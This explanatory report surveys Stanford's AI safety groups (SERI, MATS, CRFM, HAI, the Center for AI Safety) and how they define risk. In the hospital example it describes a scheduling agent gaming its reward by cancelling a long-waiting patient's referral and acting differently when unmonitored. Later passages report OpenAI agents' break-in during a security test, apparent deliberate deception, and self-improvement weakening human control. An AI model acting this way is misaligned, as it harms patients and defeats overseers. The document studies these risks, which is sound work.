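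Country rankings add the difficulty of deciding how much each strength should count. HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries and is due for an update by the end of 2026. The United States had $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, but China led in research papers, patents and industrial robots. A hypothetical ranking might give the United States 90 points for investment and 60 for research, and China 40 and 95. The United States would lead by 75 to 67.5 with equal weights, but China would lead by about 77 to 70 if research counted twice as much as investment.

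Adjusting for population also changes the order of countries. South Korea has the most AI patents per person, and Switzerland and Singapore lead in AI researchers per person. The investment figures leave out government funds, so the editors warn that they probably understate China's total. The separate measures are more useful than a single ranking, which doesn't show these choices about what to measure and how.

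Industry also helps pay for the report. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, an unofficial wiki, lists Google, OpenAI, Infosys and Quid among the funders of the 2026 edition, along with the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Google and OpenAI make models that the report compares, and Quid supplies its investment data. The editors describe the index as independent and publish the data behind its charts, so outsiders can check much of the work. They also published findings unflattering to sponsors, such as Google's lack of results on all nine safety tests. Sponsors could still influence which subjects get attention, and that is harder to check than the data.

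### Little space for the most severe risks

Five of the responsible AI chapter's 45 pages are about security and safety, as many as are given to a feature on how well AI works in different languages. The safety pages cover government safety institutes, HELM Safety and AILuminate. The chapter has no section on biological weapons or on losing control of AI. The report does track hacking skills as a capability, in the chapter on technical performance.

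The editors say in general terms that gaps in measurement limit the chapter. This reasonably explains some of the omissions, because there is no yearly data on catastrophes that have never happened. But researchers do measure some warning signs. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has estimated how quickly open models catch up with closed ones in hacking.

Incident counts can't fill this gap either. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A laboratory demonstration that harms nobody would probably not count as an incident, though the police officer's misuse of license plate data does.

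## The Existential Risks Initiative and student alignment work

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) focuses entirely on the catastrophic risks that get little space in the AI Index. It grew out of a course for first-year students. Paul Edwards had just accepted a job at Stanford when Stephen Luby, whom he had never met, emailed to ask if he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who had spent decades studying climate change and nuclear war, agreed at once, Veit reported.

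They first taught the course in 2019, and about 100 students were taking it a year later. It covers four threats: nuclear war, extreme climate change, pandemics (natural or engineered) and AI that people cannot control. Even in May 2020, Luby did not count COVID-19 as a catastrophe of this kind, because it was unlikely to change humanity's long-term course.

SERI started that month by offering undergraduates $7,500 each for a summer research project with a mentor. Open Philanthropy paid for 10 to 20 projects, far fewer than students proposed. Climate change was the most popular subject among applicants. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research, careers advice, speakers and faculty support. Two smaller funders, including Effective Altruism Funds, had added $185,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. Members of the effective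 altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many give priority to existential risk.

Later fellows worked with mentors for ten weeks in a program that SERI ran with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to Founders Pledge, the fellows' projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and a forecast of how fast AI might "take off". SERI has also published the proceedings of its 2023 and 2024 conferences.

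SERI's April 2026 symposium was on "Emerging Technologies and Existential Risk." Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, gave the opening talk. Of the seven other main sessions, two were about AI and two about defense against biological threats, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*. AI is still part of SERI's work, although Luby's lab leaves AI off its list of SERI's concerns.

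### A model of overlapping disasters

In the SERI study *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, Undheim and Ahmad (2024) examined how many disasters, close together, it would take to put humanity on a path to extinction. They wrote five scenarios for the years up to 2075: a climate catastrophe, a third world war, runaway AI, an escape of engineered organisms, and a long boom that ends in collapse. They then translated each scenario into changes in the growth of 19 indicators, such as GDP, trade and population.

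They found that the world would recover from almost any single catastrophe within 25 years, but would show no visible recovery in that time if several struck in quick succession around 2050. If three to five such catastrophes also made each other slightly worse, economic decline alone would put humanity on a path toward extinction.

These results follow largely from the assumptions. Undheim and Ahmad usually assumed that a single disaster would slow growth but keep it positive. They assumed that overlapping disasters would make growth negative, with very little rebound before 2075. If the world economy normally grows by 3.5% a year and a disaster halves that rate, the economy will still be 54% larger after 25 years. If growth instead stays at −1.75%, which rules out a recovery, the economy will be 36% smaller.

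Economic indicators are also a poor guide to some of these dangers. In the runaway AI scenario, GDP keeps rising while AI systems take over key institutions. The researchers acknowledge that their model is simplified and recommend adding deaths to it. Their study is a useful reminder that disasters can compound, but it provides little evidence about how many of them humanity could survive.

### How MATS started at Stanford

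SERI's most influential project is the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), which it no longer runs. SERI held a six-week trial of the program in late 2021 to train people for alignment research. The organizers used "alignment theory" to mean reasoning about the problem from first principles rather than running experiments.

The organizers asked the leaders of an online AI safety course to recommend promising participants, then interviewed those recommended. The people they chose were paid to study ten hours a week. Each rewrote and extended an existing piece of research, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, the only mentor, used the results to decide who could continue. Those who continued had two months to work on a problem from his list. SERI described the program as a bridge between finishing a reading group and doing research for a living.

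Open Philanthropy paid for the first program and increased its support quickly:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Open Philanthropy grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2021–22 | – | 1 during the trial | $195,000 |
| Second, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | $1,008,127 |
| Third, winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | $3,585,268 |
| Fourth, 2023 | – | – | $1,669,782 |

The participant numbers come from MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Winter 2023*. The funding total for the third cohort combines Open Philanthropy's grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that managed money for MATS, with its grants to AI Safety Support, another nonprofit.

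MATS left Stanford gradually. By summer 2022, its fellows were spending eight weeks together in Berkeley, where many alignment researchers work. Open Philanthropy still named SERI as a partner in its grants for the fourth cohort, but mentioned only AI Safety Support in its next grants. MATS has been an independent charity since 2024, according to its *Financial Transparency*.

In summer 2026, MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, from organizations including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. About 2,200 people applied. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentors for at least an hour a week. Some get funding for another 6 to 12 months. Most successors to the original theory program run experiments on language models, and others study policy, computer security or biological risks. MATS began running three programs a year in 2026.

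*A Toy Model of Universality*, a paper by fellows from the 2022 program, tested whether different neural networks learn the same task in the same way. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine operations, much as a quarter turn followed by a half turn makes a three-quarter turn. They analyzed the weights and found that the networks all learned the same general method, but the details and the order in which they learned them varied. Researchers who work out how one network does a task therefore can't assume that another does it in exactly the same way.

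### The student group and the courses

Students at Stanford started a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA), in 2022. It split off from the university's effective altruism club, partly because talks on alignment attracted students who had no interest in effective altruism. Some club members had also complained that AI was crowding out other causes. In *The Tree of Life*, Gabriel Mukobi (2022) explained that he preferred "alignment" partly to distinguish the group from the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

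Mukobi planned to invite as many students as possible to an introductory session with free food and books, move the interested ones into reading groups, and help the most promising find jobs. He estimated that an organizer working ten hours a week could support 16 students in reading groups and five more advanced members. He planned to measure success mainly by how many students went into alignment because of the group.

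By mid-2023, 100 students had completed introductory or intermediate discussion groups run by Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). Mukobi called the first year quite successful but wrote that the group had moved away from parts of his plan. SAIA now describes its mission as helping students enter AI safety careers, building a community at Stanford and doing research.

Students can also study AI safety in regular courses. CS120 is an introduction covering topics such as robustness, governance and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). CS521 is a seminar where guest speakers discuss designing and verifying safe AI systems. A third course is about future AI that is much more capable than people. Its students try to state the alignment problem formally and write a paper on some aspect of it, and they should already have taken a graduate machine learning course, according to Stanford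 University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*.

Clark Barrett, of the Center for AI Safety, and Scott Viteri, a student, received $153,820 for alignment research at Stanford, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Alignment Research*. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has also chosen projects involving Stanford professors for its first round of alignment grants, which went to 60 of more than 800 proposals.

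### Whether donors steered the students

In July 2023 the Washington Post published an article by Nitasha Tiku about rich donors who recruit students to work on the danger of rogue AI, with Stanford as her main example. According to the article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people for this work. The organization's fellowship for student organizers paid undergraduates up to $80,000 a year and offered up to $100,000 more for their groups' expenses.

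Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told Tiku, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other critics argue that the movement distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased programs deciding who gets a mortgage.

Edwards, SERI's own co-director, complained instead that students relied on online forums where writers revised their work in response to readers' comments, without review by academic experts. SAIA's founding plan gives his complaint some support. Mukobi wrote that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors," presumably those who did not share its concerns. Without outreach to skeptical experts, the group would be less likely to discover its mistakes.

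Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that biased algorithms and rogue AI both stem from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said the foundation concentrated on the more speculative risks partly because others neglected them, as they had neglected pandemics before COVID-19. Luby also found the arguments about AI persuasive, and said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried.

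The donors don't seem to have created the interest in AI risk at Stanford. The course included AI as one of its four threats from the start, and Edwards was surprised that some students cared more about AI destroying humanity than about surveillance or autonomous weapons. But the money probably affected which of the four threats students later studied. Open Philanthropy gave about $6.5 million for the first four MATS cohorts, which worked only on AI, compared with the $1.5 million it gave SERI in 2021 for education about all catastrophic risks. A student who came to SERI to work on climate change would have found many more paid opportunities in alignment.

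Open Philanthropy also had a possible conflict of interest. It hoped the people it trained would join leading AI companies and push for change from inside. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, is married to a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that stood to gain recruits.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a broader accusation in November 2025, arguing that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a small circle of effective altruists, according to Fortune (2025). Her figure is evidence that a few people pay for much of this work, but not that they caused the public's worries or that those worries are mistaken.

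Some of what the students feared is less speculative now. In 2023 Edwards dismissed the idea that AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, saying that too many people would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. The break-in by OpenAI's models during a security test in summer 2026 falls far short of that scenario, but it supports the students' view that capable models may do harmful things their developers did not intend. It doesn't resolve Gebru's objection, because even a real future danger can take too much attention from present ones.

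### What happened to the participants

There seem to be no published figures on the later careers of SERI's undergraduate fellows or SAIA's members. Founders Pledge warned donors around 2021 that SERI's effects would be slow and hard to measure, because an undergraduate may need many years to reach an influential position.

MATS has published much more about its results. It says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also counts more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in 2022–23, later founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," a quotation MATS uses to attract applicants.

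Results for individual cohorts have been more mixed. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* looked at fellows who had received extra months of support. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but the review found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and succeeded.

It is hard to tell how much of the alumni's success is due to the program. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and the most common type of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong.

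A later survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. According to the summary of the analysis, alumni credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than new skills, but the table lists research and technical skill first, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger résumé and 24 for connections.

MATS now accepts about one applicant in 18, so many of the people it admits would probably have done well anyway. Because mentors rank the applicants, MATS could test its effect more fairly by comparing the careers of the last people it admitted with those of the people who just missed a place.

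Such a comparison would still measure careers rather than safety. A job at an AI company counts as a success only if the work reduces the danger more than it speeds up the technology. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, acknowledges that nobody can directly observe a reduction in existential risk in the near term, and that the measures people use instead may be highly misleading.

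## How the groups differ in what they mean by AI safety

Stanford's alignment students and the engineers who test its aircraft software both say they work on AI safety. A glossary entry that accompanies Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) defines AI safety broadly enough to cover both, as the field that tries to ensure that AI systems behave reliably and don't cause harm. It lists accidents, misuse and loss of human control among the issues. The groups give these issues very different amounts of attention.

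### How the Center for AI Safety widened its mission

In its early membership sheet, the Stanford Center for AI Safety aimed to develop rigorous techniques for building safe systems and establishing confidence in them, so that society could adopt them successfully. Its 2026 mission is to lead research, education and policy to make AI "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity." Nobody can show that AI benefits humanity in the way an engineer can show that a drone keeps its distance from a wall.

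The list of research areas has grown too:

| Early sheet | Overview for companies, February 2026 | Website, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal techniques | Verification, validation and assurance | Formal methods |
| Learning and control | Autonomous and safety-critical systems | Learning and control |
| Transparency, including fairness | Trustworthy AI, governance and policy | Transparency; AI governance and policy |
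| – | Human-AI collaboration and oversight | Human-AI interaction |
| – | Foundation model safety | – |

Only the overview lists foundation models as a separate area. The list on the Stanford Center for AI Safety's website omits them. The overview is meant to attract corporate members, many of which use chatbots, so the difference may reflect the intended readers more than the research.

The Stanford Center for AI Safety expanded its faculty before it changed its stated mission and topics. A later sheet from the center keeps the old mission and topics but lists 15 professors instead of four, including a legal scholar and SERI's Stephen Luby.

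Members of the Stanford Center for AI Safety mean different things by safety. Mykel Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that the meaning depends on the application. In aviation it means avoiding "metal hitting metal," and for a chatbot it includes not explaining how to make a bomb. He thinks simulation can only help build a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, because the simulator may always have missed something. His co-director Clark Barrett co-wrote the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, which aims for stronger assurance than simulation can give. Another affiliate, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, studies psychological harm, which is much harder to specify than a collision. According to the Center, she works on tests of how language models affect mental health.

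### CRFM and the danger of sharing a model

CRFM's view of risk comes from its founding report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), which is organized around two ideas. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training instead of explicit design. GPT-3, for example, could take on a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability nobody had specifically trained or expected. It also became much better at addition when people put commas in the numbers. Homogenization means that more and more products rely on the same few models. The combination worried the researchers most, because companies were building on models with unknown flaws that every product would inherit.

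CRFM's researchers chose the word "foundation" in their report "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" because these models are unfinished and other people build on them. They thought "language model" was too narrow and "general-purpose model" hid the need for adaptation. They also wanted to suggest that a bad foundation is dangerous, and admitted that they could not tell whether these models were trustworthy. Critics thought the name was too flattering. At CRFM's workshop in August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik called the models "castles in the air" and said they had no foundation at all. But the report's main warning was that many products can be built on a shaky model.

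Alex Tamkin and three co-authors wrote the section on AI safety. They used the term mainly for large-scale risks from advanced AI, and described two ways a foundation model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- The same model runs several critical systems, and an unfamiliar situation makes them all fail together, including the backups.
- An institution uses a model that nobody understands to maximize something simple, such as profit or GDP, and damages the environment or international relations.

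They also explained how a model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. To predict the next word of a persuasive essay, the model may have to learn how to persuade. A robot that learns by imitating people on video might try to punch its operator if some of the videos show boxing.

Bias, misuse and security each had a separate section. By 2024, CRFM's HELM Safety leaderboard counted discrimination, fraud and harassment as safety risks and had no category for loss of control. CRFM had shifted its attention from catastrophes, which researchers could describe but not score, to measurable harms. This fits the aims Percy Liang described in Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022). He had first planned to copy GPT-3, but the plan grew into a mission to "evaluate and benchmark and document" such models. He wanted each model to come with something like a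 nutrition label.

### What "human-centered" means at HAI

In Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy set out three principles, one for each letter of HAI. The principles are that researchers should study AI's human impact and guide its development accordingly (H), that AI should augment people rather than replace them (A), and that it should become as subtle as human intelligence (I). An earlier HAI announcement, *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative*, put the second principle more broadly: AI should "enhance our humanity, not diminish or replace it."

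The first principle commits HAI to research well beyond computer science, and in 2021 HAI began trying out an ethics and society review for its research grants. The second makes job loss a possible harm even when the machine works perfectly. This can conflict with safety in the ordinary sense, since a driverless taxi that crashes less often still replaces a driver. The third calls for more capable AI, which someone worried about losing control of it might consider part of the problem.

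Li and Etchemendy named inequality, bias, privacy violations and products that companies had not properly tested. They did not mention extinction or loss of control. HAI has since made openness a central commitment, and on its *About* page it promises to release models as well as data and teaching materials. This commitment could conflict with safety, because nobody can take back a model once it has been released.

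Some of HAI's scholars want a different approach to building AI. At Davos in January 2026, Yejin Choi asked whether AI could learn human values from the start. Developers now train models on the whole internet, including "the worst part of humanity," and try to patch them afterward. Tests like HELM's can find faults in the patches but can't provide the alternative she wants.

### SERI and harm without recovery

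SERI's founders wanted to prevent risks that could destroy civilization or drive humanity extinct. Luby gave Veit an example that falls short of extinction, in which people lose all their science and art, most can no longer read, and there is "no hope of recovery." *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) takes a similar definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, which covers both extinction and an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. By this standard, a disaster that killed millions would not be existential if humanity eventually recovered.

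The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life," which could include machines. A future in which worthwhile AI replaced people might therefore be acceptable under his definition but would clearly violate HAI's second principle.

SERI's scholars consider more than sudden disasters. In CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an interview about SERI's 2023 conference, Luby said that more than eight billion people depend on trade, which depends on trust. If that trust collapsed, shortages of food, water and energy could follow. AI could contribute to such a collapse without taking over. Trond Undheim also discussed biased predictions, a subject closer to HAI's usual concerns.

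Dan Zimmer, another SERI scholar, warned that people have used the goal of saving humanity to justify excluding or even killing others. He did not want to leave such decisions to "a small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists." The students' online alignment forums, which Paul Edwards has criticized, are a more specialized community than Zimmer wants.

The table simplifies all this, and many researchers would not fit neatly into one row:

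| Group | What counts as harm | What counts as evidence | Who must act | What would show success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | A system breaks a stated requirement | Proofs, simulated failures and estimated failure rates | Engineers and the companies that use the system | No violations within stated conditions, or very few |
| CRFM | Harmful output, and flaws that spread from one model to many products | Test results and public documentation | Model developers and outside testers | Outsiders can check and compare models, and developers fix what they find |
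| HAI | Damage to people's work, rights or opportunities | Studies of how AI affects people, from many disciplines | Universities, companies and governments | People keep control of decisions and share the benefits widely |
| SERI | Extinction, or a collapse without recovery | History, scenarios, expert reasoning and warning signs | Governments and researchers | The catastrophe never happens, though this wouldn't prove that the work prevented it |

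### An AI agent that schedules hospital treatment

Suppose a hospital buys a language-model agent that reads doctors' referral letters, decides how urgent each case is and books operating rooms. The hospital wants to know whether the agent is safe. None of the four groups certifies medical software, but their methods suggest how each would approach the question.

An engineer from the Center for AI Safety would ask for rules that no surgeon may be in two rooms at once, every patient marked urgent must have surgery within 14 days, and nobody may wait more than 60. A small program could check each schedule before the hospital uses it. If the engineer proved the program correct, the guarantee would cover every schedule the program approved, however the agent had produced it. But the guarantee would not cover how the agent read the letters, so if it marked a dangerous tumor as routine, the patient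 could wait 59 days without any rule being broken. Kochenderfer would probably advise the hospital to run simulations, start with one clinic and expand slowly, as Waymo did with its driverless cars.

CRFM's researchers would test how well the agent reads letters. If it missed 20 of 2,000 urgent letters, they could report a 1% error rate on those letters and compare it with other models' rates, but they could not promise the same rate for next year's patients. They would also ask whether the developer had trained the model on the test letters.

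They would also want to know which model other hospitals use, because a test at a single hospital would not show how likely several hospitals are to misread the same letter. A patient with a rare condition might apply to three hospitals, each with a system that misreads 5% of such letters. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all three misread her letter is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. If the hospitals share one model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is 5%, or 400 times as high.

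A researcher from HAI would look at how the schedule affects patients and staff. Suppose the average wait falls from 30 days to 24, but the 90% of patients who speak fluent English wait 22 days on average and the other 10% wait 42. The engineer could call the schedule safe because it obeys all the rules, but the HAI researcher probably would not. The engineer could add a limit on the gap between groups, and fairness has been among the Center's topics from the start. But first someone has to notice the gap and decide how large a gap is acceptable.

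HAI would also prefer the agent to help the scheduling clerks instead of replacing them. This protects patients only if the clerks have time to think about each booking, and a clerk who has to approve 300 a day may soon approve them all without checking them.

SERI would have little to say about a mistake at one hospital, even a fatal one, because it would not threaten civilization. Its scholars might worry more if most of a country's hospitals used the same agent and it failed during a pandemic, after everyone had forgotten how to schedule operations without it. This could happen even if every hospital had passed its own tests. Tamkin and his co-authors had the same worry about shared models.

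The alignment students would ask what goal the agent is actually pursuing. Suppose nine patients on the list have waited 20 days and a tenth has waited 55, for an average of 23.5 days. An agent rewarded for shorter waits could cancel the tenth patient's referral and lower the average to 20. The schedule checker would find no error because the patient would no longer be on the list. The hospital could forbid cancellations, but the students would then ask what else the agent might do, particularly when it predicts that it isn't being monitored.

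### How much weight to give risks nobody has observed

Tamkin and his co-authors acknowledged that catastrophic risks may be much more speculative than misuse or security flaws, but pointed out that they are far larger. If AI had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people this year, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. If the chance were one in ten million, it would be 800. Nobody has data that could show which probability is closer to the truth, so people who agree about the value of human life can still disagree completely about priorities.

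Benchmarks and scenarios will not settle it either. Early failures are more useful evidence, although people interpret them differently too.

HAI's founders did not mention loss of control in 2019, but by September 2026 its scholars were debating it in public. In *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, which Stanford HAI published that month, three of them discussed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Diyi Yang said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to meet their objectives, but that it stood out that hundreds of agents had worked together for so long. Surya Ganguli argued that groups of models can behave in ways that single models do not, and that the science of such groups is only beginning. Rob Reich worried most about what looked like deliberate deception.

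Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, is not convinced that such incidents point to human extinction. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he calls that inference "very religious" and recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. But the break-in was an observed failure of the barriers that companies rely on, so it should count for more than a hypothetical scenario.

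Kochenderfer worries that people will become dependent on AI systems before anyone properly understands them. A hospital could make this mistake with an ordinary scheduling program that has no goals of its own.

### Whether capability or institutions set the pace

Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, has since started a research organization called STABL with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, his co-authors on marginal risk. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains their position with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects.

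Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives in the corner for people who expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles. They put some of the industry's strongest critics there too, because these critics focus on slowing the technology down. In the opposite corner are people who want AI to fit existing institutions and professions. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in a third corner, which they consider neglected. They expect AI to improve quickly but think that people and organizations will determine how fast society changes.

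Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. They agree with skeptics that AI won't soon cure nearly every disease, because clinical trials take years, but they want to know whether better methods and rules could shorten the delay. They apply the same thinking to AI's dangers. They see alignment as only one of several defenses and want society to put more effort into resilience. A hospital, for example, might keep staff who can schedule operations without an AI agent.

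Their position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay drew objections from people who expect AI to escape human control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replied that the need for better governance and technical progress on alignment "cannot be overstated." Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, argues that the danger is already visible. Prospect quotes him as saying that researchers are catching AIs in lies they were neither instructed nor trained to tell.

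If he is right, slow adoption by hospitals offers limited protection. A hospital may take years to approve an agent, but an AI company can run a new model on its own computers immediately and could use it to build a better one. Some evidence suggests that this is speeding up progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's test scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the study and withheld the most useful evidence from the public, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

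Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. Narayanan adds that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need people and have become only moderately faster.

He says people can stay in control as long as they have enough opportunities to oversee the process, but he concedes that AI that improves itself without them could weaken that control. He considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power. California's November proposals include limits on such self-improvement, so people who disagree about how soon it will happen could still support the same rule. The argument about institutions is convincing for hospitals, but much less so for an AI company's own data center.

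### Whether disclosure or proof should come first

CRFM's work mostly starts with disclosure, while Barrett and the other proponents of guaranteed safe AI want developers to show that a powerful system meets a specification. Limited time and money may force a choice between the two approaches.

For the hospital, the order depends on the task. It can write down the rules for surgeons and rooms and check the schedules without learning anything about the model, so it makes sense to start with proof. It has no such rule for reading letters correctly, so it first needs to know what the developer trained and tested the model on, and then needs an independent test. A published error rate would let the hospital choose a better agent or keep a doctor in charge of urgent cases, though it would not make the agent safe.

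Disclosure also matters after something goes wrong. Suppose a patient complains that the agent misjudged her referral. A proof that no surgeon was ever in two rooms at once would not help her. The hospital may blame the company that sold it the agent, and that company may blame the developer of the underlying model. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that there was no established way even to pass such complaints back to the developer.

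Neither order works well for the dangers that concern SERI. Disclosure comes too late if the first failure is irreversible, and nobody has managed to write a specification for an AI that never escapes human control.
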